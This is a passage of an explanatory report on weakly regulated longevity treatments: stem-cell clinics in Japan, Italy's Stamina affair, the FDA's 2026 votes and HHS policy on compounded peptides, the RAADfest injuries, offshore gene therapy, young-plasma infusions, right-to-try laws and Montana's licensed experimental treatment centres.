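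On 10 March 2026 a woman in her sixties died during the same kind of treatment at another Ginza clinic. The ministry's *Improvement Orders under the Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine* (2026) describes how outside parties, including the Korean Biostar group, sent lists of patients to the clinic and the cell laboratory, which then supplied treatment based on those lists. Outsiders were therefore making decisions that the law expects the clinic's doctors to make. The ministry had not established the cause of death by August.

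In an article on an emergency order against a Tokyo cancer clinic, the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that a related clinic in Fukuoka kept treating people after the ministry had twice asked it to stop. Inspectors found that at least five of its patients had developed symptoms such as chills or fever in 2023, and that the clinic had never reported them. It closed in July 2026. A clinic in Osaka and the company that ran the cell laboratory changed their names. A new name makes a clinic's record harder for patients to find, though it does not prove an attempt to escape scrutiny.

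Both women who died had sought treatment for chronic pain, not a fatal illness. Two deaths are few compared with the roughly 155,000 treatments that clinics reported in 2025, but that total includes injections into joints and gums, and both women died during infusions into a vein. The risk of death per infusion must therefore be higher than the risk per treatment, though the total isn't enough to calculate how much higher. After the first death, the ministry warned that infused cells can cause fatal blockages in the lungs or disturb the heart's rhythm.

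The official count of injuries is even less reliable. Clinics have filed fewer than ten reports a year of illness or injury that treatment may have caused. The ministry learned of unreported cases in Fukuoka only by inspecting the clinic. On 19 November 2026 it suspended an immune-cell treatment for advanced cancer at another Tokyo clinic, after a tip-off led it to several serious illnesses that the clinic had not reported. Anyone who defies such an order can face up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ¥3 million, or both.

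An amendment in force since 31 May 2025 extended Japan's clinic law to gene therapy given directly to patients and lets officials inspect the organisations that run the committees. The ministry's *Orders under the Cartagena Act* shows why this was needed, reporting that in May 2026 the government ordered 33 private clinics to destroy viruses they had been using without permission in gene therapy, including for cancer patients.

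Japan's law still leaves out substances that cells release, such as exosomes, which clinics can sell instead of cells. The ministry's *Terms of Reference of the Working Group on Revising the Act* (2026) lists this gap and the quality of committee review. It also lists the question of how to judge whether registered treatments that clinics provide outside research are worth giving, which officials had still not settled nearly twelve years after the register opened.

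### Italy's Stamina affair

The Stamina Foundation, which began in Italy in 2009, offered patients with neurological diseases mesenchymal stem cells that it said it could turn into nerve cells. *Stem cell therapy* (Solarino, Laforgia and colleagues, 2015) describes the idea that such cells can become nerve cells as poorly substantiated and widely contested. Many of the patients had diseases that no accepted treatment could stop, so they and their families were desperate.

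Stamina reached patients through compassionate use, which allows a seriously ill patient with no authorised treatment to receive an experimental one outside a trial. Zettler (2015), in *Compassionate use of experimental therapies*, says Italian law arguably did not allow it in this case. But judges granted access amid intense public pressure, including street protests. *A few ethical issues in translational research for gene and cell therapy* notes that public hospitals gave the cells to many patients without a standardised study protocol. Doctors therefore learned little, even though patients took the risks of an experiment.

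Parliament then agreed to fund a proper trial, but the government halted it after experts reviewed the protocol. In 2015 Stamina's founder, Davide Vannoni, settled criminal charges, including fraud, through a plea bargain.

A judge in such a case hears from one family whose relative is declining and has no other option. Almost any chance of benefit seems to justify the risk, because the harm of refusing is obvious. But whether the risk is justified depends on how likely the treatment is to work, and a judge is no better than the family at estimating that. Zettler concludes that expert agencies are probably best placed to decide, under more specific rules, though hard cases would remain. Families could fairly reply that an agency may be too cautious, because it is more likely to be blamed for allowing a harmful treatment than for refusing a useful one. In the Stamina case, however, the experts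 objected to the protocol itself, which would have been just as faulty however great a family's need was.

The affair ended because the treatment was no longer available. Stamina was a single organisation that depended on hospitals to give its cells, so the authorities could stop the treatment without pursuing hundreds of independent clinics. The diseases were still incurable, and families presumably still wanted a cure. Desperation explains the strength of the demand for Stamina better than its timing, because families had also wanted a cure before 2009 but protested only after someone offered them a particular treatment and officials obstructed it.

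### Advertising law across borders

Consumer agencies can act against clinics under laws on misleading advertising, as the FTC did over injections for joint pain. *Combatting Unlicensed Stem Cell Interventions through Truthful Advertising Law* (Ogbogu, 2016) proposes using such laws more widely, because many countries already have them and their consumer agencies cooperate through international networks. The Philippines went further in 2013 with rules specifically for stem-cell treatments and their advertising.

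EuroStemCell's *Consumer protection, advertising and unapproved stem cell treatments* summarises an analysis of American, Canadian and Australian law by the legal scholar Barbara von Tigerstrom. Authorities often judge an advertisement by the overall impression it gives, so they may still find it misleading if it has a disclaimer in small print. Accurate statements can also be misleading, such as a clinic's list of genuine but irrelevant papers.

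The law generally does not restrict enthusiastic news reports or testimonials from people with no tie to the clinic, even though these can persuade patients. Agencies also have limited time and money, and may know little about stem cells. Above all, each country can enforce its laws only within its own borders, and a claim illegal where the patient lives may be legal where the clinic operates.

Clinics can take advantage of differences between countries' rules. In 2012 the FDA won a permanent injunction against Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company that sold laboratory-grown bone marrow cells. Sipp reports that the company moved that service to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and kept selling a same-day version in Colorado. John Brinkley made a similar move in the 1930s, when he began broadcasting from Mexico. Clinics can now reach customers in other countries through a website.

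Regulators have more power over the parts of the business that stay in the customer's country. The woman who died in Ginza in March 2026 was Korean. In Asia Business Daily's *Korean Woman in Her 60s Dies During Treatment*, Korean officials say that clinics in Korea appear to have collected patients' fat tissue before treatment in Japan. They add that paying those clinics or other agents a commission for patients could break Korean law, even if the infusion takes place abroad. Regulators can fine a local recruiter or close a local collection clinic, but they can do much less about a foreign clinic that finds customers through its own website and keeps no staff or money in the customers' country.

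## Peptides, young plasma and offshore gene therapy

Many people, most of whom are not dying, now inject peptides in the hope of aging more slowly. They buy them from websites, wellness clinics and pharmacies. Some of the same customers fly abroad for gene therapy, and for a while they could also buy infusions of young people's blood plasma. Foreign clinics are hard to regulate, and peptides sent by post can be even harder.

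### What peptides are and how people get them

Peptides are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The FDA has approved dozens as drugs for conditions such as cancer, obesity and diabetes. Lifespan Research Institute's *Two People Almost Died at RAADfest. We Went to the Experts* calls Ozempic and similar drugs the biggest success so far.

The peptides that longevity clinics promote, such as BPC-157, epitalon and MOTS-c, are different molecules from Ozempic, so its success is not evidence that they work. The FDA has approved none of them. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) lists better energy, sleep and sex drive among the benefits that proponents claim. *Four Red Flags and One Truth Amid the Peptide Hype* (Maxmen, 2026) reports that one promoter, the podcaster Gary Brecka, says peptides aren't drugs. But an injection sold to heal wounds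 is clearly a drug under the broad federal definition that the FDA used against stem-cell clinics.

Peptides are also hard to make without impurities. Chemists build the chain one amino acid at a time. BPC-157 has 15 amino acids, so it takes 14 joining steps. If each step works 99% of the time, only 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%, of the chains are correct, and the manufacturer has to remove the rest. Faulty chains and clumps can trigger an immune response, and slides from FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee* (2024) warn of reactions as serious as anaphylaxis, a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic response. Controlling these impurities takes sophisticated manufacturing and testing.

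Many buyers get peptides without seeing a doctor. Websites sell them in vials labelled "research use only", which lets the seller claim that nobody is supposed to inject them. The ingredients often come from dubious overseas suppliers, according to NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026).

Others get a prescription and go to a compounding pharmacy, which makes medicines for individual patients, such as a liquid version of a tablet for a child who can't swallow one. Section 503A of the federal drug law exempts these medicines from premarket approval and from the manufacturing standards that bind drug companies, but it limits their ingredients. A pharmacist may use a substance that has an official quality standard, is part of an approved drug, or appears on an FDA list called the "503A bulks list". The popular longevity peptides have depended on getting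 onto that list.

When the FDA considers a substance for the list, it weighs the substance's chemistry, its safety, any evidence that it works, and how long pharmacists have used it. A substance can therefore get onto the list without proof that it works. Listing also does not make every source of an ingredient acceptable. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding's *Understanding Law and Regulation Governing the Compounding of Peptide Products* (2024) told pharmacists that they may not use material labelled for research only.

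### The FDA's list and the 2026 votes

While the FDA evaluated substances for the list, it sorted them into categories. It generally tolerated compounding with those in Category 1. Category 2 was for substances that raised significant safety risks, and in September 2023 the agency added more than a dozen peptides to it. McDermott's *PCAC backs majority of peptides in two-day public meeting* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, says this effectively stopped pharmacies from using them.

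The FDA's label "significant safety risks" reflected reports of harm for some peptides, but very little data for most of the popular ones. The FDA's *Certain Bulk Drug Substances for Use in Compounding* cites case reports of melanoma and other serious problems in users of melanotan II, and a study in which patients died after receiving intravenous ipamorelin. The agency found no data on people taking KPV, MOTS-c or TB-500. Supporters can fairly object that the label exaggerates what the FDA knew, but anyone who injects KPV does so without any human safety data that the agency could find.

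No one had filled that gap when the peptides left Category 2. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, says he has used some peptides, and in February 2026 he announced that the government would reconsider them. In April the FDA said it was removing 12 from the category because the companies and groups that nominated them had withdrawn their nominations, according to Orrick's *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026). The agency had done the same with four others in 2024, according to its *Bulk Drug Substances Nominated for Use in Compounding Under Section 503A* (2024). Its website still lists the old safety concerns beside the withdrawn peptides.

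In July 2026 the FDA took seven of the 12 to its Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee. The FDA proposed in its briefing document to leave all seven off the list (FDA, 2026), but the committee backed six of them. The table shows the votes, as McDermott reports them, beside the human safety data the FDA had found.

| Peptide | Uses the FDA reviewed | Human safety data | Yes–no–abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
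| BPC-157 | Ulcerative colitis | None or limited | 8–6–1 |
| KPV | Wound healing, inflammation | No human exposure data | 8–6–1 |
| TB-500 | Wound healing | No human exposure data | 8–6–1 |
| MOTS-c | Obesity, osteoporosis | No human exposure data | 7–5–2 |
| Emideltide | Opioid withdrawal, insomnia, narcolepsy | None for the proposed route | 6–7–1 |
| Epitalon | Insomnia | None for the proposed route | 7–4–1 |
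| Semax | Reduced blood flow to the brain, migraine, facial nerve pain | None or limited | 8–5–1 |

A federal committee considered epitalon for insomnia, not ageing. A clinic can now tell customers that the committee supported epitalon, and they may not know which use it considered.

The votes were close, and the one on BPC-157 would have been a tie if one supporter had switched sides, so the committee's membership mattered. Maxmen reports that many members were new appointees with financial stakes in the peptide industry. Haleem Mohammed, who voted yes, is the chief medical officer of a chain of men's clinics that sells peptides. Kennedy's department says that every member met the FDA's ethics requirements. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, which includes pharmacy organisations, has petitioned the FDA to disregard the votes, arguing that the government broke federal law in how it formed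 the committee.

Supporters reasonably argued that simple peptides are hard to patent, so companies have little reason to pay for trials, as with metformin. They also argued that pharmacies would be safer than the grey market. Opponents replied that patients would mistake a listing for an endorsement, and that the proper route was to run the trials. Both sides are probably right about the problems they stressed, but a listing would not produce any trials.

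### Kennedy's enforcement policy

On 28 October 2026, before the FDA had changed the list, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) filed a notice that it does not intend to act against state-licensed pharmacies, federal facilities or doctors that compound the six peptides. Steinzor (2026), in *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy*, points out that the notice came from Kennedy's office, not the FDA. While reviewing the draft, White House officials met a peptide doctors' academy, the telehealth company Hims & Hers, the compounders' trade body and one consumer group.

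Grossi (2026), in *HHS Draft Policy Eases Enforcement on 6 Compounded Peptides*, says that compounders must meet ten conditions, including a prescription for a specific patient, traceable ingredients, quality testing and reports of harm. The policy is a nonbinding draft, and HHS can withdraw it if a safety problem appears.

HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) justifies the policy partly by "significant interest" in the peptides and the lack of approved alternatives. Popularity is a poor reason to believe that a product is worth taking, since William Bailey sold 400,000 bottles of Radithor, a radium drink.

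HHS's argument about contamination is much stronger. People are already injecting peptides from anonymous suppliers, and a pharmacy that tests its ingredients should sell them something cleaner. The benefit depends on how many switch. Joshua Fritzler, who runs two pharmacy companies in Florida, told NPR that small compounders could not meet demand, and the policy leaves out the larger facilities that could produce more. If official tolerance leads more people to try peptides and pharmacies can't supply them, some of the new users will buy from the same anonymous suppliers online.

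The FDA's earlier enforcement discretion for stem-cell clinics was at least meant to give them time to seek approval, although none had won it when the policy ended. The peptide policy lasts while the FDA works on the list, which could take years. States may also refuse to follow it. Ohio's pharmacy board has suspended pharmacies for compounding peptides such as BPC-157, and McDermott thinks it is uncertain how the committee's votes will affect state enforcement. The committee is due to consider five more peptides, including melanotan II, by the end of February 2027.

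### RAADfest

In July 2025 two women left the Revolution Against Aging and Death Festival (RAADfest) in Las Vegas by ambulance and were put on ventilators. The festival charged more than $400 for a ticket and promised pathways to an "unlimited lifespan". For the first time, it also had a hall where people could buy treatments on the spot.

ProPublica reported that the women, aged 38 and 51, had received peptide injections at a booth run by Kent Holtorf, a Los Angeles doctor who had no licence to practise medicine or dispense drugs in Nevada. Holtorf said he had hired someone who was licensed there. According to the police report, a nurse practitioner with a Nevada licence injected one woman. Another doctor, who apparently lacked the necessary licences, mixed the vials and injected the other woman.

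Both women felt as if their tongues were swelling, struggled to breathe and had racing hearts. By the time they reached hospital, one had a breathing tube, and the other could not open her eyes or control her neck muscles. Both recovered. Police had heard that as many as seven people might be ill, but the festival's organisers say the local health district confirmed only these two cases.

Investigators considered infection, contamination and a fault in the drug, but nobody has publicly established the cause. A doctor who had spoken at the festival thought the symptoms sounded like an allergic reaction. An allergic reaction could explain the swelling and breathing trouble, but it doesn't typically cause loss of muscle control.

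Holtorf said that only six people at the booth received peptides. If one user in 1,000 normally has a reaction this severe, the chance that two or more of the six would have one independently is about 1 in 67,000. Even if all 60 people treated at the booth had received peptides, the chance would be only about 1 in 600. The women had also received different mixtures. A shared cause, such as a contaminated ingredient or a mixing mistake, is therefore more likely than two separate allergies. The product would still be at fault in that case, because customers inject the peptide together with anything else in the syringe.

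Holtorf was almost certain that the peptides were not to blame. He said he had put everything he knew into an artificial intelligence app, and that it had produced a 57-page report which "basically says that it is impossible it was the peptides". He would not say what cause the report gave instead. The app could not rule out the peptides from Holtorf's account alone, because it could not test a vial for bacteria or detect a dosing error he didn't know about. Holtorf was also unsure which manufacturer had supplied the peptides, which made it even harder to rule them out. Police recorded him as saying that they came from Forgotten Formula, a private association that says public authorities have no jurisdiction over its doctors, but he later denied it.

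The festival's organiser, James Strole, said that a science board had vetted the providers, yet he didn't know that Holtorf needed a Nevada licence or that he lacked one. Other doctors evidently knew the rules, because 103 had obtained the special licence that Nevada requires at such events. The state had banned "Botox parties" in 2017 but had no similar rule for a festival offering gene therapy and blood filtering. Nevada later imposed fines of $5,000 to $10,000, roughly the price of one or two stem-cell treatments and a small expense for a busy clinic.

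RAADfest's customers resemble enthusiasts more than desperate patients. Strole and two partners also founded People Unlimited, where members pay up to $255 a month for weekly meetings with people who "want you to live as much as they want to live". Both partners have since died, one of Parkinson's disease and the other of breast cancer. The meetings continue, and members may be paying for companionship as much as for the treatments.

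### A death in New York

In July 2026 a 27-year-old woman died after an intravenous infusion at a wellness clinic in New York City. The drip was supposed to contain NAD⁺, a molecule that cells use to produce energy and repair DNA. Lifespan Research Institute's *NYC Woman Dead After Receiving a “Longevity Infusion”* reports that police charged the clinic's owner, who had no American medical licence, with reckless endangerment and unauthorised practice of a profession. He said he had trained in the Dominican Republic. A court released him without bail and took his passport.

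The cause of her death was still unknown when the institute reported the case. The infusion may have contained NAD⁺ or something else, and the clinic may have contaminated it, given too much or given it too quickly. A charge also does not establish guilt. Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher who has criticised both this trade and the FDA's excessive caution, advised people to wait for the medical examiner's findings.

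She would not have found NAD on the FDA's list of risky substances. In 2024 the agency had it in Category 1, among the ingredients that pharmacies could generally use while the FDA evaluated them. Listing ingredients can do little to stop untrained people from giving infusions.

There is little evidence that NAD⁺ lengthens life. Some NAD⁺ levels fall with age, and a related compound that raises them improved the survival of mice in one study but not in the larger government programme. At 27 she would have had about 55 years left, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from each infusion would shorten her life by an average of two days. That would be a small loss if the treatment worked, but nobody has shown that it adds any time.

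### Gene therapy abroad

Peptides usually clear the body soon after a person stops taking them, but gene therapy gives cells new genetic instructions that may last for months or years. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission before it tests such a product on people. Several companies serving the longevity market have gone to other countries instead.

Elizabeth Parrish, the founder of the American company BioViva, took two gene therapies in Colombia in 2015. One carried the gene for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. The next year, BioViva announced that the telomeres in her white blood cells had grown from 6.71 to 7.33 thousand DNA units, and presented this as about 20 years of rejuvenation. The increase was 9%, and critics replied that telomere tests can vary by about 10%. Even a real increase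 would have been only a surrogate marker, like a lower score on a biological-age test.

Six people with dementia in Mexico later received BioViva's treatments. They had far more reason than Parrish to take the risk, but dementia can leave a person unable to weigh it, so a relative may have to decide. Six patients are also too few to show that a treatment is safe. Even if none of them is seriously harmed, the true risk of serious harm could be as high as 39%, because at that rate six patients in a row would still escape it about one time in twenty. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell a real improvement from the good and bad spells common in dementia.

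Libella Gene Therapeutics, a company in Kansas, asked $1 million for a place in a telomerase trial in Colombia and said its treatment might reverse ageing by as much as 20 years. Researchers normally pay for trials themselves, and charging participants weakens the science. Hardly anyone would pay $1 million for an even chance of a placebo, so a trial at that price will struggle to include a proper comparison group. Researchers also worry that adding telomerase could help an early tumour grow, because most cancers switch it on to keep dividing.

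Minicircle, a Texan company, sells a cheaper and probably less risky treatment. For about $25,000, it injects customers with the gene for follistatin, a protein that encourages muscle growth. The gene is carried on a small ring of DNA designed to stop working after a year or two. Customers travel for the injection to Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, where businesses can choose which country's regulations to follow or propose their own. Minicircle has reported more muscle and a lower biological age in its customers, but it has not shown that anyone lives longer. Its data come from its own small study, which had no placebo group and whose participants may well have been exercising hard.

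Próspera's own legal position is shaky. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, but the zone went on operating and brought a multibillion-dollar claim against the country. A customer with a complaint in five years' time can't be sure which court would hear it. (Montana's licensed clinics may soon spare Americans the trip.)

BioViva and Libella used viruses to deliver genes. Recipients often develop immunity to the virus, which may then block a second treatment that uses the same type. A healthy person who buys an unproven gene therapy at 45 could therefore be ineligible for a proven one at 60, which strengthens the argument for waiting.

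### Ambrosia and the FDA's warning

Ambrosia, a Californian company, charged $8,000 for a litre of plasma, the liquid part of blood, from young donors. The idea came from experiments in which scientists joined an old mouse to a young one so that they shared a blood supply, and some of the old mouse's tissues recovered better from damage. Receiving a litre of plasma is very different from permanently sharing a blood supply. Ambrosia ran a trial that had no placebo group and that participants paid to join.

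On 19 February 2019 the FDA warned the public that young plasma had no proven benefit against ageing, memory loss or several diseases, and that infusions could cause allergic reactions and lung injury. Ambrosia announced the same day that it had stopped treating patients. Most stem-cell clinics, by contrast, kept selling treatments through years of lawsuits and letters from regulators.

Ambrosia was unusually vulnerable to an FDA warning. It was a single, famous company, so everyone knew whom the FDA meant even though the warning did not name it. A stem-cell clinic could reasonably expect the agency to overlook it among more than a thousand others. Ambrosia also had to get its plasma from blood banks, which depend on the FDA for their licences and would not want to be part of a scandal. Peptide sellers, by contrast, can switch factories. Italy's Stamina Foundation had a similar weakness to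 Ambrosia's because it needed hospitals to administer its cells.

The FDA's warning interrupted Ambrosia's business only briefly. Before the end of 2019, the company's founder, Jesse Karmazin, was offering young plasma again. He could argue that doctors were allowed to use it off-label because plasma is already an accepted treatment for some bleeding disorders. The warning had not settled whether the business was legal.

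### The case for self-experimenters

People who try treatments on themselves, know what they are doing and publish the results have the best claim in this market to be left alone. They deceive nobody, and if they are wrong they bear most of the harm. "Why should I need permission to save my own life?" Ivan Morgunov, who runs the gene-therapy company Unlimited Bio, asked Lifespan Research Institute. He said he was in the business mainly to get a combination of treatments that the normal rules would never let him have in his lifetime.

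Morgunov also argued that age-related diseases kill 62 million people a year, thousands of times more than experimental treatments could. His figure is close to the total number of deaths worldwide from all causes. More importantly, a high death toll does not make any particular treatment more likely to work, although it does make an effective one more valuable.

The complaint about slow trials is stronger. An entrepreneur known as Reason, who runs Repair Biotechnologies, says that the cost and effort of getting a drug approved have more than doubled in twenty years, and doubts that drugs were dangerously under-tested before. Australia lets ethics boards and trial sites approve many first human studies without a central regulator, and these studies cost about half as much as in North America. Reason asks whether anyone thinks this is radically unsafe, which is a good question for the FDA.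 The Australian example is weaker support for Próspera or RAADfest, because Australia's rules make trials cheaper, whereas the clinics mostly sell treatments without running proper trials.

Reason hopes that medical tourism will grow until regulators at home have to respond. Kaeberlein also thinks informed adults should be free to travel for treatment, but objects that this trade rarely produces good data. Customers who feel better give testimonials, while injuries often go unreported. Oliver Medvedik, the institute's chief science officer, would welcome patients joining trials that shared their results.

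Self-experimenters could run more blinded tests on themselves when a treatment's effect is quick and wears off. Someone who takes a peptide for sleep could have a friend fill the syringes with the peptide for one week and salt water for another, in random order, and repeat this for ten pairs of weeks. A useless peptide would have only about a 1% chance of coming out ahead in at least nine of the ten pairs. This would be far better evidence than most peptide clinics offer. Brown-Séquard could also have avoided his mistake with a test like this.

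Such a test doesn't work for ageing, since a person can't live through the same decade twice, or for a gene therapy that stays in the body. Barry Marshall experimented on himself in 1984 by drinking a culture of stomach bacteria to show that they caused inflammation, and he had a result within two weeks. Someone who injects telomerase at 45 may wait forty years for a result and will still have nobody to compare themselves with.

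## Right-to-try laws and Montana's licensed clinics

More than twenty American states legalised laetrile in the 1970s and early 1980s, although nobody had shown that it helped people with cancer. Laetrile is closely related to a substance in apricot kernels and can release cyanide in the body. Promoters claimed the cyanide killed tumours and spared healthy tissue. Federal law still banned shipping it between states, so many Americans went to clinics in Mexico, much as customers for gene therapy now fly to Honduras.

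Right-to-try laws let patients obtain experimental drugs without the regulator's permission. The early laws covered only dying people. Montana now licenses clinics to sell experimental drugs to people who are not dying and may not be ill.

### Laetrile in court and in a trial

A group of terminally ill cancer patients sued the federal government for access to laetrile, and a federal appeals court in Denver ruled for them. The court accepted the nothing-to-lose argument, holding that the legal tests of safety and effectiveness did not reasonably apply to people who would die of cancer whatever they took.

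In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the safety and effectiveness tests for drugs do not apply to dying patients. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Congress had made no exception for these patients and that both tests still made sense for them. A drug can be effective without curing anyone if it delivers the longer life, reduced pain or better physical condition that its maker claims. It is unsafe for a dying person, as for anyone else, if the possible benefit does not outweigh its potential to injure or kill.

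Marshall also worried about people who were not dying. Doctors often cannot tell that a cancer patient is terminally ill until afterwards, so someone whose disease might have responded to ordinary treatment could take laetrile instead. The later studies of patients who refused conventional treatment suggest that he was right to worry. He cited earlier supposed cancer cures, including coloured floodlamps and "Fountain of Youth" mixtures of spices, oil and suet, as examples of what could be sold to dying patients without legal protection.

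In 1982 Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic and colleagues at other cancer centres published a trial of laetrile in 178 patients, most of them still in good general condition. The patients also received the diet, enzymes and vitamins that promoters recommended. Among the 175 whose results the doctors could assess, one had a partial response, but the tumour soon grew again. Several patients had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or nearly lethal levels of cyanide in their blood.

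The trial had no comparison group, but advanced tumours rarely shrink on their own, so the lack of responses was still evidence against laetrile. If the drug had shrunk tumours in one patient in twenty, the chance of a result this poor would have been about 1 in 800. Promoters had been selling laetrile since the 1950s and could have run such a trial at any time.

### From Abigail Burroughs to the federal Act

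Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student with head and neck cancer, died in 2001 after failing to get the experimental drug cetuximab. Her doctor had thought it might help, and in 2006 the FDA approved it for that type of cancer. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which argued that the Constitution gave terminally ill patients with no other options the right to buy drugs that had passed Phase I trials.

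Two of three judges agreed with the Alliance in 2006, but the full D.C. Circuit reversed their decision eight to two the following year. The Alliance had compared taking an experimental drug to self-defence. The majority replied that the right to self-defence did not extend to drugs nobody had shown to be safe or effective, and that the Alliance should take its case to elected politicians.

The FDA already had a procedure, expanded access, for seriously ill people who have no satisfactory treatment and cannot join a trial. The patient's doctor has to find a company willing to supply the drug, then apply to the FDA and to an institutional review board, an ethics committee that oversees research on people. UAMS (2025), a medical university in Arkansas, gives its doctors a checklist that covers both applications. The FDA says its form takes less than 45 minutes to fill out.

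The surgeon David Gorski, a longstanding opponent of right-to-try laws, reports on the website Science-Based Medicine that the FDA approves about 99% of these requests. That is good evidence that the agency rarely blocks access, but it does not measure how many patients get the drug they want. Suppose that 1,000 patients ask for a drug, companies turn down 600, and the FDA approves 396 of the remaining 400. The approval rate is 99%, yet fewer than 40% of the patients receive the drug. Companies may refuse because they have little of the drug to spare or fear that a death will complicate its approval.

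According to Gorski, the campaign to bypass the FDA began in 2012, when executives of Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, approached the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank. The executives considered expanded access too cumbersome. The institute wrote a model law, and most states passed a version of it. The model law covered patients with a terminal disease and drugs that had completed Phase I. Companies could charge patients the cost of making the drug but did not have to supply it.

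Congress passed the Right to Try Act in 2018. Under the Act, people with life-threatening conditions no longer need permission from the FDA or an ethics committee to try an experimental drug if they have exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of that drug. Companies must report each year on what they supplied, and the FDA's published summaries have listed only a few drugs a year. Donald Trump claimed in 2024 that the Act had saved thousands of lives, which Gorski calls false.

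The Act removed the FDA's veto, which the agency almost never used, but left the drug companies' veto in place. Low use of the Act is therefore to be expected, and does not mean that few dying people wanted experimental drugs.

### How Montana widened its law

Montana's first right-to-try law, passed in 2015, resembled the Goldwater model. *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* describes how the state then widened it. In 2023, SB 422 dropped the requirement that the patient be terminally ill. Its sponsor, state senator Ken Bogner, had support from the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, a group that lobbies for longer healthy lives. SB 422 had substantial support from both parties, but its 2025 successor, SB 535, passed narrowly.

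SB 535 created a new kind of business, the experimental treatment center. Niklas Anzinger, an investor in Próspera, the privately run zone in Honduras, told MIT Technology Review that he had helped draft the bill with several biotech companies he did not name. The state health department wrote detailed rules, received comments on 134 points, and put the final version into force on 25 July 2026.

A company can now set its own price and sell an experimental drug through a licensed Montana clinic. Hamzelou (2026), in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, reports that the market is theoretically open to anyone who gives informed consent and can pay. Under the 2025 law, the clinics may accept digital currencies. A licence costs $10,000 to apply for and $5,000 a year to renew, according to Montana Code Annotated's *Licensure of experimental treatment centers*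 (2025).

Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) requires a patient to have a recommendation from a treating doctor, physician assistant or advanced practice nurse. The law does not require that person to be independent of the clinic. The patient must also have "evaluated" FDA-approved alternatives, but need not have tried them. The department's draft rules said "attempted", and the department deleted the word after commenters objected that the law did not require it.

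The patient and the person recommending the treatment must both believe that approved treatments are unlikely to achieve the patient's "desired health outcomes", or are not practically available. This requirement is easy to meet for someone who wants to slow ageing, because the FDA has never approved a drug for that purpose. Anzinger says a patient does not need a defined disease. The final rules are slightly less clear, since they require the desired outcome to be specific to "the patient's condition".

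### The Phase I requirement

To qualify, a treatment must have completed Phase I and must not yet have FDA approval for general use. It must also either remain in an FDA-approved trial or have a safety record documented by a "qualified medical institution". *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* presents the safety record as an alternative to Phase I, but the Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services told commenters in its *Notice of Adoption* (2026) that every treatment must have gone through Phase I. The safety record can therefore replace only the requirement to remain in a trial.

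A qualified medical institution must work under a regulator that meets international or equivalent standards. The department declined to list acceptable regulators in its rules, so it is unclear whether a trial in Próspera would count. As worded, the law could also allow a drug that passed Phase I but failed to work in Phase II and was dropped from development, provided its safety record was good enough.

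Phase I trials are a weak test of a treatment. Hamzelou notes that some involve as few as ten healthy people. A drug that seriously harms one user in twenty has a 60% chance of harming none of ten volunteers this way. ER-100, the gene therapy that Life Biosciences is testing in the eyes of up to 12 people, could meet Montana's Phase I condition before anyone knew whether it treated glaucoma, let alone ageing.

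The new Montana law's requirement of a Phase I trial is a low bar, but it would exclude much of what longevity clinics sell. The FDA found no record of anyone having taken KPV or TB-500, two of the peptides that federal officials now let pharmacies compound. A Montana clinic could not sell either until someone ran a Phase I trial.

### The review board and its fee

Each clinic must set up or hire a review board, which must approve a treatment before the clinic can offer it. The board needs at least five members, including a Montana doctor, an expert in clinical outcome data and an ethicist, and none may have a stake in the clinic. It must meet at least monthly. Its members must document that the treatment meets recognised safety standards, that its risks are reasonable in light of its benefits and that the consent procedure is understandable, but they do not have to find that the treatment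 works.

Infinita, Anzinger's organisation, announced the first board in July 2026. Its members are the oncologist James Burke; the bioethicist Jessica Flanigan, who has written a book in favour of self-medication; and three well-known figures in ageing research, Matt Kaeberlein, Jamie Justice and Felipe Sierra. A company pays $12,500 for a review. The board belongs to a private company in Infinita's group and changed its website after Bogner complained that it looked like a state body.

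Infinita pays the board members a flat fee out of the application fees, and Anzinger says their decisions are independent. A flat fee is sensible because members earn no more for approving an application. But Infinita still gains if more companies apply, and companies will prefer a board that is likely to approve their drugs. For now they have only one board to choose from, but Anzinger says other groups are free to start their own. A strict board could then lose clients to a lenient one, as with Japan's private review committees.

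Gorski considers the present members mostly unobjectionable but asks what would stop disreputable clinics from creating a friendlier board. The ban on financial interests would stop the crudest arrangements. The clinic must also give the state the members' credentials. However, the rules do not say how much expertise an ethicist or researcher needs, and when a commenter asked for a definition of "ethicist", the department replied that the dictionary had one.

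### What patients learn and what they pay

The consent form must describe the best, worst and most likely outcomes. After Phase I, nobody can say with much confidence which outcome is most likely, though for most drugs an accurate form would state that the patient will probably not benefit. Patients also sign an agreement that states the cost, names the phase of testing the treatment has reached, and reproduces the law on immunity from lawsuits.

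Commenters asked for documents that a sixth-grader could read, a plain explanation of the immunity law, a cooling-off period for non-urgent treatments, and standards for advertising. The department refused all four protections. It said that patients were responsible for understanding what they signed, and that advertising was outside the scope of the rules. Florida, by contrast, requires doctors to state in every advertisement for an unapproved stem-cell treatment that the FDA has not approved it.

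Patients owe the full cost unless their contract says otherwise. If a patient dies, the clinic can recover an unpaid bill from the estate but not from the heirs. Insurers do not have to pay for the treatment or for complications that follow it. Someone who pays $50,000 for an injection and has a serious reaction could face a large hospital bill as well.

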